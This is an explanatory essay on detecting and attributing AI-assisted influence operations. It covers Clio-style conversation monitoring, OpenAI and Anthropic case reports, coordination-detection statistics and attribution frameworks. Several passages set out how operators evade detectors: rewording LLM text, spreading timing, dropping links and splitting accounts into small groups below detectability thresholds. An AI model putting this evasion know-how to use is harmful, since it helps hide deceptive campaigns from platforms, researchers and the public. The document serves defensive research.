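Missing signals are evidence too. In this example, 40% of operation accounts lack any given signal, compared with 80% of ordinary ones, so its absence halves the odds that an account belongs to an operation. An investigator who looks for 15 independent signals and finds ten should halve the odds five times, which lowers the probability from 37% to about 1.8%. Investigators can easily forget this and count only the signals they find when an account already looks suspicious.

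A single rare document can outweigh a long list of weak signals. Suppose one operation account in five contains a progress report on running fake personas, and only one ordinary account in a million does. Finding such a report multiplies the odds that an account belongs to an operation by 200,000, which gives a probability of 67%. Four independent weak signals raise it above 99%. But these results depend heavily on the one-in-a-million figure, which may be too low because journalists and researchers also paste such documents into chatbots. If the true figure is one in 100,000, the report alone gives a probability of 17%.

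### Clio and later systems

Before investigators can count an account's signals, they have to notice the account. People can't read every conversation, and most users wouldn't want them to. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns without that, and Alex Tamkin, Miles McCain and colleagues described it in *Clio* (2024). It works roughly like this:

1. Summarise: a model reads each conversation and notes a few attributes, such as the language and what the user wanted done, leaving out names and other private details.
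2. Cluster: software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups the summaries whose numbers are close together.
3. Describe: a model gives each group a title and a short description. Clio drops groups with too few users or conversations, and a further automatic check looks for private details that slipped through.
4. Review: analysts browse the descriptions, arranged from broad themes to narrow ones, and look into groups that seem odd.

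Suppose Clio had processed the data-centre comments. A typical summary might be "user asks in Chinese for a short English comment by an American parent worried about electricity bills". If Clio grouped hundreds of these together, an analyst could see that almost all the complaints from supposed Americans had been requested in Chinese, even if no single comment looked suspicious.

Anthropic has reported that its Clio tool found a network of automated accounts using similar prompts to write spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the pattern across the accounts did, and the company removed them. The researchers also tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

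Spammers with near-identical prompts are easy to detect, but an operator translating a genuine Moldovan poll would probably be grouped with the many people translating news and wouldn't stand out. The minimum group size, which protects privacy, also hides small operations. Anthropic also runs Clio on some of its traffic for safety investigations, and restricts those results to a small number of authorised staff.

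Anthropic later applied a similar idea to models that operate a computer, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025). A model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so that a reviewer can spot, for example, a click farm whose individual clicks are harmless. *Urania* (2025), by researchers at Google, strengthens the privacy protection with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that any one conversation has almost no effect on the published summary. This protects a dissident who confides in a chatbot, but it would also hide an official asking for help with a report, and one such account exposed a large Chinese programme.

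### "Cyber special operations"

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and would soon become prime minister. ChatGPT refused to help with the plan, which drew on real public concerns, such as the cost of living and American tariffs, but also involved fake accounts and complaints to politicians from supposed foreign residents.

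At the end of the month, the user asked the model to polish a status report. OpenAI recognised the campaign in the report as the one its model had refused to plan. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Editing a report is one of the most routine chatbot requests, but the earlier request in the account's history made it much clearer what this report described.

The user had also brought other reports, which described a far larger programme of what the user called "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. According to one report, a single province had 300 operators. Across the reports, the user mentioned over 100 tactics and activity on more than 300 foreign platforms.

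Many of the tactics involved fabrication, such as a fake obituary for a living dissident or forged American county court papers. Others used genuine material, such as a website that published sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents. In another case, plain-clothes officers reportedly put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed them, and circulated the pictures as if the posters were authentic. If the photographs were unaltered, a provenance credential would have confirmed that without showing who put the posters up.

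Of these claims, OpenAI could best corroborate those about the Takaichi campaign. The status report named a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", and investigators found it in small quantities on X, Pixiv and Blogspot. The accounts' creation dates clustered around late October, after the user had asked for the plan. The hashtag was also so obscure that few outsiders could have known about it.

Other matches are weaker evidence of inside knowledge. The user called the website about dissidents the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", which was the wording of the logo on a site that OpenAI had publicly linked to a Chinese operation in 2024. The false death story had also been in the news, so a well-informed outsider could have described both. The only evidence for the posters and the court papers is what the user said about them.

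One update recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments. This figure is fairly believable, because an official inventing successes would probably have chosen a better one. The reports also claimed that harassment had driven some dissidents to give up, but three X accounts named as targets were still active at the end of November.

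### Dark Clark

Internal reports also helped expose Dark Clark, OpenAI's name for the Russian operation behind the Social Research Center. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write updates for unspecified superiors, and less often to generate fake material. According to Bot Mutiny, in most cases OpenAI didn't see them use its models to create campaign content, so an output classifier looking for propaganda would have had little to inspect.

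The centre published honest work by the researchers whom "Mia Clark" had recruited. Lautman writes that the operators paid the researchers' salaries and directed their work. OpenAI identified more than 60 articles published through the centre. If the researchers had used ChatGPT, their histories would probably have shown people interviewing experts and writing up the results. An investigator would rightly have cleared them and might also have cleared the centre. The evidence of deception was in the accounts of the people who managed the researchers.

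Besides forging leaked documents, the operators used ChatGPT to write scripts for fake audio recordings, Antoniuk reports. He also reports that fact-checkers and officials publicly rebutted at least some of the operation's false claims. By their own account, the operators emailed schools in May 2026 in the name of Lima's regional education authority. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera, according to NPR.

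The email was forged, but it apparently led to a real event. A journalist could then have reported accurately that a school in Lima had honoured Bandera, and a fact-checker who called the school would have confirmed it. The forgery is unusually hard to catch from the news coverage because it came before the event being reported.

The European politician's response is also why OpenAI gave Dark Clark a Category Five rating. The rating reflects how far the Bandera story spread and apparently wasn't affected by the centre's genuine research.

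The operators' reports are good evidence of what they were trying to do, but investigators need outside confirmation of what the operators achieved. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's warning that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". They were writing to their bosses, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI found the Peruvian and Polish articles itself, but the claim that several schools obeyed the email and sent back photographs comes from the operators.

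False boasts can also mislead investigators about who the operators are. The Dark Clark users claimed credit for a fabricated story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Lautman notes that others had already linked that story to Politology. The users may have worked for Politology or taken credit for another group's work.

### Operators who name their employer

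The Iranian operators Anthropic labels GTG-34001 told Claude which institutions they worked for and what their roles were. Their VPNs and foreign phone numbers could confuse someone looking at connection records, but didn't hide this information from someone reading the chats.

Operators have practical reasons to tell a chatbot who they are. A person who wants a letter to a ministry gets a better draft by explaining who is writing, and usually has to name the institution in the letter anyway. Operators may also think of a chatbot as office software and forget that another company runs it. In an unrelated Cambodian fraud case, OpenAI reported that individual workers identified themselves to ChatGPT as scammers, in one instance by giving "scammer" as their occupation when asking for tax advice.

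A single mention of an institution in a chat is weak evidence that the user works there, because the user may be lying. A contractor might claim to work for a ministry to sound important, or to frame the ministry. The evidence is much stronger if the same institution keeps coming up over several months in draft letters, deadlines and complaints about colleagues. Someone planting a false trail would have to keep up the pretence through hundreds of routine requests, without knowing whether anyone would read them.

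### False alarms and privacy

Many honest people have histories that resemble an operator's. An Iranian journalist in exile in Berlin might prompt in Persian, ask for help with English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and pitch them to editors under a pseudonym to protect her relatives at home. She might also use a VPN because she fears surveillance. The Iranian operators whom Antoniuk describes did all of these things, but they used seven false names and drafted internal reports on their work. An investigator would need to look for those differences before acting.

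Translators are at risk too, because they produce text in several languages for clients whose documents they upload. Reporters who study influence operations may look even more suspicious. Lautman describes an investigation by Forbidden Stories, a journalism network, that drew on leaked internal documents from Politology. A reporter who had a chatbot translate such files would have an operation's plans in their history, and a company that treated those files as proof would ban someone exposing the operation.

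Somebody has to look at these people's conversations to tell them apart from operators. The exile's history might contain her sources' names or questions about her asylum case, and a leak could endanger people who had never used the chatbot. Systems such as Clio can narrow the search so that reviewers read less. But eventually a reviewer has to read what a suspected user wrote, or the company has to act without knowing whether that user is an operator.

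The account's owner may not have written the prompts. In one of Anthropic's cases, hackers used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If an influence operation used a stolen key, its prompts would appear in the key owner's history.

### What the company never sees

An AI company can't see what happens to the text its model generates once the user copies it elsewhere. OpenAI couldn't confirm how Fish Food's comments got from ChatGPT to the accounts that posted them. It also couldn't determine whether anyone had sent the supposed Hong Kong consultancy's emails.

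Other parts of an operation may pass through a competitor's model. No Bell's user asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use with Google's Gemini, so OpenAI could see the prompts but would have had to find the resulting pictures elsewhere. In another case, OpenAI and Anthropic each disrupted an operation by the same actor, but OpenAI learned that Anthropic's case was linked to its own, which it called "A2Z", only after Anthropic published its findings.

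Anybody can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The prompts then stay on those computers, so the developer can't review them or ban the user. According to the Chinese official's reports, teams had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, but the anti-Takaichi memes it found online did not appear to come from its own models.

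Operations that rely on authentic material can switch to open-weight models especially easily, because translating a wire story or rewording a newspaper article doesn't require the best model available. DC Weekly's operators rewrote news with GPT-3 in 2023, and current open-weight models are far more capable. The Chinese official still used ChatGPT to polish the status reports, perhaps for convenience or for better prose. If the official had used a model on the office's own machines instead, OpenAI would have seen only one refused request about a Japanese politician and might never have learned of the wider programme.

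## What coordination and shared infrastructure reveal

An operator who runs a language model on their own computer can prevent AI companies from seeing the prompts, but the operator's accounts still have to post in public. If forty accounts promote the same article, each post may seem sincere and independent, and the coordination becomes visible only when someone compares all forty. Social media platforms can make that comparison, as can outside researchers if they have access to the posts.

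Such comparisons produce two kinds of evidence. Behavioural signals come from what accounts do and when, such as posting in bursts or sharing the same links. Network signals are ties between accounts, websites or servers presented as independent, such as a single system shared by 70 local newspapers.

### From shared links to clusters

Most studies use some version of a method that Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) described in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. They assume that people who don't know each other act fairly independently, so a surprising likeness between two accounts needs an explanation. For shared links, the steps are:

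1. Build a table with a row for each account and a column for each link, and fill in how often each account shared each link. Leave out accounts with too few posts to judge.
2. Give rare links more weight than popular ones.
3. Compute how similar each pair of rows is.
4. Keep only the strongest ties.
5. Look for clusters, meaning groups of accounts that those ties connect.

Hashtags, pictures, reposts or posting times can take the place of links.

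The usual weight, called inverse document frequency, is

weight = ln(N / n)

where N is the number of accounts in the table and n is the number that shared the link. Multiplying each entry by its link's weight turns account A into a list of numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, and account B into b₁, b₂, b₃. Their cosine similarity is

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

This equals 1 when two accounts shared the same links in the same proportions, and 0 when they have no link in common.

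Suppose the table covers 10,000 accounts. Half of them shared a viral link, which has a weight of ln(10,000/5,000), or 0.69. Only five shared a link to an obscure blog post, which has a weight of ln(10,000/5), or 7.60. If A and B each shared these two links and nothing else, their lists are identical and their similarity is 1. C and D both shared the viral link too, but C's other link went to one obscure post and D's to a different one, each with five sharers. Their similarity is

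0.69² / (0.69² + 7.60²) = 0.48 / 58.3 ≈ 0.008

Without the weights it would be 0.5. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different weight, ln(1 + N/n), which gives 0.02. The five people who shared an obscure link form only ten pairs, while the 5,000 who shared the viral link form about 12.5 million, so having the viral link in common is almost no evidence about C and D.

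This calculation doesn't depend on whether the linked article is true. A and B would score 1 whether the obscure post was a forgery, a recipe or a careful report on electricity prices, so an operation can't evade this measure by sharing only accurate material.

An operation may still escape detection by sharing only popular material. Accounts that promote Reuters stories share links with thousands of honest people, and the weighting discounts those links. The evidence then has to come from the combination of stories each account shares. Suppose 10,000 accounts each link to ten stories, picked at random from 200 equally popular ones. Two accounts will usually have one story in common or none. The chance that they have six or more in common is about one in two million, but 10,000 accounts make nearly 50 million pairs, so about 25 pairs would match that closely by chance. Eight stories in common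 would be much better evidence, because even one such pair would almost never occur by chance. Real people don't pick stories at random, however, and two supporters of the same party will choose many of the same ones without having heard of each other.

Researchers deal with this partly by keeping very few ties. Pacheco and colleagues kept the top 0.5% when they compared reposts about the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer organisation. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) kept only the top 0.001% and then examined each cluster by hand.

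### GTG-54002: seventy newsrooms on one deployment

GTG-54002 is Anthropic's label for a network of fake news sites run by a French advertising agency, LKM Company. The network published in about 20 languages and mixed invented material with real journalists' stories, which Claude rewrote with a political slant. The operators sometimes had one story rewritten with opposite slants for different audiences, or added politics to a story that had none. They also made up the journalists named in the bylines.

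The timing of the sites' articles suggested that they were working together, though their opinions might have made them look like rivals. On 11 September 2025, sites in the network published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, adjusting the tone for each region. Numerous X accounts coordinated to spread the links.

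Near-simultaneous articles on the same subject point to a common cause, which may be innocent. If three unconnected newsrooms each published one article on a subject at a random moment in a 12-hour day, all three would appear within three minutes of each other about once in 19,000 days. But honest publishers' timing isn't random, because a news agency's story or the end of an embargo can make dozens of them publish at once. Copying can also be quick. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) collected posts from 195 public Telegram channels and found that one forward in ten came within about two minutes of the original post.

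The sites' infrastructure was stronger evidence. The operators had registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and served all the sites from a single software installation. This let Anthropic connect about 70 sites to one operator's account. The network also had a matching X account for each site and more than 250 accounts that commented on the articles, most of them created in June and July 2025.

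A shared server, like a shared link, is better evidence of coordination when few others use it. Millions of unrelated websites rent space from the same few hosting companies, so a common host is weak evidence that two sites are connected. A shared deployment that one customer controls is much stronger evidence, because a website is very unlikely to end up there by accident.

Shared infrastructure shows common control, which can be honest. A newspaper chain may run dozens of local titles on one publishing system, often with much of the same copy, but it can name its owner and reporters. The French network instead presented its sites as independent local newsrooms and gave them fictitious staff. The deployment showed that the sites weren't independent, without anyone having to fact-check 8,913 articles.

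### Tech and Tariffs: the same stranger's post

OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes two groups of X accounts whose connection OpenAI couldn't establish from its own chat records. One group posted ChatGPT-made cartoons and comments about American trade and technology policy. Much of that was ordinary political opinion, though the operators also requested antisemitic comments and harassed Chinese dissidents. From late 2025, accounts in the other group falsely claimed that their ChatGPT data had been compromised and that their lives had suffered. OpenAI's models apparently hadn't written any of these stories, so there were no prompts to trace.

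Investigators instead looked at how the accounts behaved on X. Accounts with the data-theft story repeatedly amplified the cartoon group and reposted one of its ChatGPT-written posts, which claimed that US intelligence agencies had hacked mobile networks. On another occasion, accounts from both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated, verified user within a few hours.

Thousands of strangers may quote a famous politician on the same afternoon, so it matters how many people quoted a post and who they were. OpenAI checked every account that had quoted this post, and all of them appeared inauthentic. They were created in late 2025, had few or no followers and had posted very little. X appears to have suspended all of them without OpenAI's help. The stranger's post was therefore close to the obscure link in the example. If hundreds of ordinary users had also quoted it, the overlap between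 the two groups would have meant much less.

OpenAI concluded only that the groups were "likely" part of one operation. A business that rents out fake accounts could produce the same overlap while working for two separate clients, and the quoted posts do not rule that out.

OpenAI was more cautious about linking the cartoon group to the earlier "Nine—emdash Line" operation. One account in the group had posted an image of the Philippine president that accounts from that operation had also shared. The company called this insufficient to connect the two, which is sensible, because anyone can save and repost a picture.

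### How accurate the method is

The investigators in a company's case report usually start with accounts they already suspect. To test whether the method can find an operation without such leads, researchers need data with the operation's accounts already labeled.

Pacheco and colleagues didn't have such marks. They tried the method on five Twitter datasets and judged the results by hand. One search, for accounts that had posted the same pictures of the 2019 Hong Kong protests, found three clusters with 315 accounts. One cluster supported the protesters and two opposed them. Another search found six accounts that passed seven usernames among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, apparently to raise money from both sides.

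Twitter released the complete tweets of accounts it had removed, giving later studies labeled examples to work from. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) used 49 million tweets from operations grouped into six datasets: China, Cuba, Iran, Russia, Venezuela, and Egypt and the United Arab Emirates together. They compared accounts on five features: the tweets they reposted, the links they shared, the order of their hashtags, how quickly they reposted certain users, and the wording of their tweets.

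One measure of a detection method is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random operation account as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When Luceri and colleagues kept only the strongest ties and chose the best cut-off for each comparison, shared links scored 0.72 on average. Similar wording, the comparison closest to a content check, averaged 0.52, hardly better than guessing.

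They raised the average AUC to about 0.83 by changing two steps. They connected two accounts if any of the five comparisons did, and they ranked accounts by centrality, which is high for an account tied to many other well-connected accounts. Many weak similarities can then count for more than one strong one. Combining comparisons helped because accounts behave differently from one operation to another. The shared-links network included 94% of the Russian accounts but only 44% of the Cuban ones, while fast reposting picked up 71% of the Cuban accounts and 12% of the Chinese.

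*Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) criticizes this kind of fusion for treating every tie above zero as equally meaningful. Recent work tries to fix that with a null model, a simulation of what the data would look like if accounts acted independently. Silva and colleagues shuffle the links among accounts, keeping each account's activity the same and each link's popularity roughly the same. For each real pair of accounts, they then calculate a p-value, which is how often a pair in the shuffled data matches at least as closely.

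A raw similarity score can be misleading because it depends on how much the accounts post. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts both had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. For the less active pair, the p-value was below 0.01, meaning that such a high similarity would rarely arise by chance. For the more active pair, it was above 0.9, because accounts that post that much overlap heavily even when they are independent. When two independent accounts have each used hashtags 500 times, their similarity is typically above 0.9.

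Silva and colleagues tested eight variants on nine operations. The best had a mean AUC of about 0.75, but its scores varied widely. It ranked the accounts of one Venezuelan operation almost perfectly, at 1.0, but scored 0.34 on an Iranian one, where it usually ranked ordinary accounts as more suspicious than the operation's own.

In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) used data from 26 operations to test whether accounts acted on the same items at suspiciously close times. They report the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation with the share of the operation's accounts that the method finds. Their best median score, for reposts, was 0.62. The best of 20 earlier methods scored 0.39 on the same operations, although the comparison isn't exact.

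In theory, combining M equally strong and independent kinds of behaviour lowers the signal needed for detection by a factor of √M. In their results, however, each kind involved a different part of the operation, and the combined data performed worse than the best single kinds. Combining is still useful to an investigator who doesn't know an operation's habits in advance.

### Why the scores flatter the method

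All these scores depend on Twitter's lists, and Twitter never fully explained how it identified the accounts. If its staff looked for shared links and bursts of reposts, a method based on the same signals will match their results. Operations that hid better aren't on the lists, so they don't count as misses in any study.

The ordinary accounts used for comparison were also sampled differently from the operations' accounts. Researchers found them by searching for the operations' hashtags on the same dates and kept at most 100 tweets from each, whereas the operations' accounts came with everything they had ever posted. Iannucci and colleagues noticed that their crudest null models, which treat almost any shared timing as suspicious, recovered the operations best. They suspect this is an artefact of the sampling, because two posts a minute apart look like an unlikely coincidence when an account's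 record stretches over years, but not when it covers a few busy days.

For the 0.62 result, they also gave their method the number of the operation's accounts to find, which no investigator would know.

The mix of accounts also doesn't resemble a real platform's. After Silva and colleagues removed accounts with too little activity, the United Arab Emirates data contained 2,822 operation accounts and 450 ordinary ones. A program that flagged every account would have been right 86% of the time. This mix affects the share of flags that are correct, but not the AUC.

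Luceri and colleagues also trained a classifier on marked accounts from all the countries. It found 70% of the operation accounts, and 95% of the accounts it flagged did belong to operations. About 6% of the accounts in their data belonged to operations, which implies that it wrongly flagged roughly one ordinary account in 450. If one account in 1,000 on a platform belonged to an operation, and the classifier detected operation accounts and wrongly flagged ordinary ones at the same rates, only about a quarter of its flags would be correct.

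The evidence is also getting old. The 503 Cuban accounts in Luceri and colleagues' data date from 2010 to 2020. In October 2026, Silva and colleagues tested their method on a Cuban operation with the same number of accounts. The operators in both studies worked before ChatGPT existed.

### How small a group can be

Iannucci and colleagues also worked out when a group is too small to find. They measure the strength of coordination, s, by averaging −ln(p) − 1 over all pairs in the group, where p is each pair's p-value. For independent accounts the average is zero. With n accounts in the data and k in a small coordinating group, no test is reliable if s is below

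√(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1))

and the fast tests they studied work once s is above

√n / (k − 1)

Other formulas take over for large groups. The values are easier to read as a typical p-value (technically a geometric mean), which is about 0.37 for accounts that act independently. For 10,000 accounts, the formulas give roughly these thresholds:

| Accounts in the group | No test is reliable unless the typical p-value is below | Fast tests work once it is below |
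|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 500 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

A group of 500 accounts is detectable with hardly any synchrony because it contains so many pairs. A group of 20 has to be extremely synchronised before a fast test finds it. Between the two thresholds, checking every possible group would work in principle, but there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ ways to choose 20 accounts from 10,000.

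These figures assume that every pair in the group coordinates equally and provides independent evidence, which isn't true of real accounts. Still, they suggest that a careful operator would split 500 accounts into 25 groups of 20, each promoting different articles, to make them far harder to find. Ordinary data cleaning can also hide small groups. Silva and colleagues ignore any link shared by fewer than ten accounts, which would remove the obscure link from the example.

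A search for clusters returns some even when no real cluster is detectable. Iannucci and colleagues found 51 combinations of an operation and a behaviour in which detection was theoretically impossible under one of their null models. A standard test still reported an unusually dense cluster in 47 of them, but the median F1 score was zero. A dense cluster in a striking network diagram is therefore only a reason to look at the accounts.

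### Fans, activists and colleagues

Plenty of honest people coordinate. Supporters of a movement agree on a hashtag, a union asks its members to share a statement, and fans organise to make a song trend. Pacheco and colleagues warn that their method identifies coordination but not its intent or authenticity.

The largest cluster in one of their own studies shows why. On 22 October 2018, shortly before the US midterm elections, 404 accounts posted the same sequences of hashtags. They were using an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president to call for stricter gun control whenever somebody died from gun violence. The app apparently posted on behalf of people who had signed up for it. Some of its claims didn't match the records of the Gun Violence Archive, a non-profit organisation, but those errors don't mean the campaign's supporters were fake.

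Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2024) ran into the same difficulty in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, which covers posts about the US election on X, Facebook and Telegram in May and June 2024. Links are useful for comparing platforms because an article has the same address everywhere. The researchers found a large cluster connecting X accounts and Telegram channels, many of which promoted conspiracy theories and partisan sites. The coordinated accounts made up about 1% of the Telegram channels but posted nearly half of all links to Russian state-affiliated media, and none was linked to a media organisation.

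That is a good reason to investigate, and the researchers call it potential foreign interference. But nobody had labeled the accounts in advance, so the study has no accuracy figure, and some of its clusters look innocent. On Facebook, a comparison of wording flagged 16 accounts that all belonged to The Young Turks, an openly left-leaning media network whose pages had good reason to post similar text. On X, a group of 19 accounts mostly shared Fox News links, and many had similar profiles about religion and conservative principles. They may have coordinated secretly, or they may just have liked the same outlet. The study's title calls such activity "inauthentic", but the method tests only for similarity between accounts.

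It helps to compare suspected accounts with ordinary accounts that discuss the same subject. Luceri and colleagues saw possible signs of collaboration between states in their maps. According to Iannucci and colleagues, a 2025 study that included ordinary accounts for comparison found no statistical evidence for the coordination between states that earlier work had suggested. Three members of Luceri's team worked on that study. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) had already reported that a classifier became less accurate on legitimate communities, or operations, that were missing from its training data.

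Ordinary users can also converge on the same true stories, as the Americans in Goel and colleagues' study did when they shared mainstream articles alongside fake ones. An investigator therefore needs evidence of deception as well as similarity, such as invented biographies or hidden common control. (Critics also find the platforms' rules on coordination vague.)

### Campaigns that vary their text and timing

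Operators know that platforms look for coordination. According to OpenAI, the Data Center Bandwagon team's report on Facebook recommended backup accounts and separating the accounts' activity so that the platform wouldn't connect them. But the report also recommended that the accounts interact, which would create the ties that the separation was meant to avoid.

Language models can make coordination easier to hide. Antonakaki and Ioannidis planted campaigns written by a language model in real Telegram data, so they knew which messages belonged to the campaigns. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or close timing failed once a campaign reworded its messages, spread them out over time or dropped the links. Comparing messages by meaning across languages still found loud campaigns, even translated ones, but missed quiet ones. This method also wrongly flagged ordinary channels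 at different rates depending on their political perspective.

The planted messages were invented. Genuine news would probably be harder to distinguish from the messages around it, because honest channels report the same events in similar terms. But an operator who wants people to read a particular article has fewer ways to avoid detection, since the accounts have to link to the article or copy it. If they drop the link, they evade one detector, but readers can no longer click through to the article.

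Schroeder and colleagues expect operators to go further. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Science, 2026) describes swarms of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying their tone and content, and adapt to reactions as they happen. Such agents would need little human supervision and could work on several platforms. Existing detectors look for accounts that are too similar to be independent, so they might miss agents with different slang, faces and posting rhythms. Co-author Filippo Menczer also helped develop the method that Pacheco and colleagues described.

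Much of this is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues try to separate what researchers have documented from what they expect. Anthropic's cases show that parts of it are already in use. Some operators kept instructions, approved sources and evasion rules in shared files, so the people producing the content didn't need to coordinate with or even know each other. AI agents may not need detailed orders either. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) describes simulations in which agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag. Agents with minimal information about their peers coordinated almost as strongly as agents that discussed strategy together.

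That would leave investigators fewer messages between conspirators to find, but the agents in the simulation still converged on one hashtag, and a table of accounts and hashtags shows such convergence well. A larger swarm is also easier to detect, because thousands of accounts pushing one claim form millions of pairs, and even faint similarities add up unless the operator divides the accounts among many claims.

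Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms scan continuously for unusual coordination and let outsiders audit the results. They expect attackers to respond by training swarms to imitate the bursts of activity in real grassroots movements. They aim to make operations harder to run and easier to discover, since they don't think detection can be foolproof. Swarms are harder to find if they have to post rarely, split into small groups and avoid repeating links, but they also lose some of the advantages of coordinating many accounts.

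### Who can get the data

Outside researchers need posts to make these comparisons, and they have lost some of their sources. Cinus and colleagues collected their Facebook data through CrowdTangle, a now-closed tool for searching public pages and groups. Telegram lets researchers download public channels but doesn't publish lists of operations it has removed. Silva and colleagues write that data on past and current operations is extremely difficult to obtain because most platforms lack transparency.

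Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to request data from platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. One way is to apply to the company for data that anybody can see on the platform, such as public posts. These researchers may work for a university or a non-profit organisation, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data.

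Researchers who want data that the public can't see need approval from the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base. They must belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the company a formal request. The company can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Detailed rules for these requests have applied since 29 October 2025.

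Public posts are enough to build the table of accounts and links. Private data could in principle add the evidence that platforms' own investigators rely on, such as signs that one person logs in to many accounts. A company may resist sharing data that reveals how it detects such accounts. Requests for either kind of data must serve research on systemic risks in the EU, including risks to elections and public debate. A team studying fake grassroots posts before Kenya's 2027 election would have to show a connection to the EU or get the data another way.

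## From a detected operation to a named sponsor

A platform that finds forty linked accounts can remove them without knowing who pays for them. Most readers want to know who was behind the accounts, and the answer can involve up to four claims, which usually need increasing amounts of evidence:

- The accounts: these accounts or websites are linked.
- The operator: this person or team runs them.
- The organisation: this company, agency or party employs the team.
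- The sponsor: this government or client ordered the work.

Suppose an investigator is 99% sure the accounts are linked. If they are, she is 95% sure who runs them. If she is right about the operators, she is 85% sure who employs them, and if she is right about the employer, she is 60% sure that a particular ministry ordered the campaign. The chance that all four conclusions are right is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.60, or about 48%. She has good reason to ban the accounts, but her full attribution to the ministry is about as likely to be wrong as right.

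Investigators don't always detect an operation before they identify its sponsor. An intelligence agency that intercepts a ministry's instructions may know the sponsor before anyone has found one of the operation's accounts.

*Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale, which starts with the country an operation is run from. A phrase like "Russian operation" may mean only that the operation is run from Russia. A marketing agency in St Petersburg could be working for a ministry, a local businessman or a client abroad.

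Governments can also be involved without giving orders. Smith and colleagues use terms such as "state-encouraged", "state-shaped" and "state-coordinated", which also appear in Jason Healey's earlier scale of state responsibility for cyberattacks. On that scale, a government encourages outsiders as a matter of policy, shapes their work by giving them some support, or coordinates it by suggesting details. In a case study of a campaign about corruption, Smith and colleagues concluded with high confidence that the Russian state's role lay between shaping and coordinating.

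### Who holds the evidence

*Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022) sets out the underlying framework, which distinguishes three kinds of evidence. Technical evidence is digital traces such as IP addresses and domain registrations. Behavioural evidence is how the operators work, including when their accounts post and whom they amplify. Contextual evidence covers what the material argues, the politics around it and who would benefit. A legal and ethical assessment then helps an organisation decide whether to name anyone publicly.

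Each kind of evidence can come from open sources, which anyone can examine, from proprietary data held by companies, or from classified intelligence. An outside researcher might find that the websites the forty accounts promote have the same registered owner. The platform can check much more, including the account creation dates, email addresses and egress IPs (the addresses from which a user's traffic reaches the internet) listed in Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2024). An intelligence agency might have intercepted messages between the operators and whoever pays them.

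Because companies rarely publish their technical evidence, many researchers rely on the companies' conclusions. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 reports by 24 organisations. Of these, 19 made their own attribution, 26 cited somebody else's, ten added evidence to another organisation's attribution, and four named nobody. In one of the reports, Graphika said it couldn't independently verify a platform's attribution to Russian military intelligence. Several reports that name the same sponsor may therefore all rely on a single attribution.

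Governments also hold back evidence. The Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election was unusually detailed, but officials redacted 46% of its section on influence operations. Pamment and Smith warn that heavy redaction can mislead readers into thinking the analysts had only weak data. Companies have commercial reasons for caution too, since a government they name may shut them out of its market or retaliate with regulation.

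### What each signal can support

The signals described in earlier sections don't all support the same claims:

| Signal | What it can support | How it can mislead or be planted |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Links between accounts, if the wording is rare; the operator's language | Many people share a language or an opinion, and anyone can insert a foreign phrase |
| Account history | The operator; often the organisation; sometimes the sponsor, if the user uploads contracts or orders | VPNs, stolen accounts, boasts, contractors who name a client they only hope to win |
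| Coordination | Links between accounts | Sincere supporters act together, and one amplification service can work for several clients |
| Infrastructure | Links between websites; the operator; the organisation, if billing or registration records name it | Shared hosting, resellers, hacked servers, false registration details |

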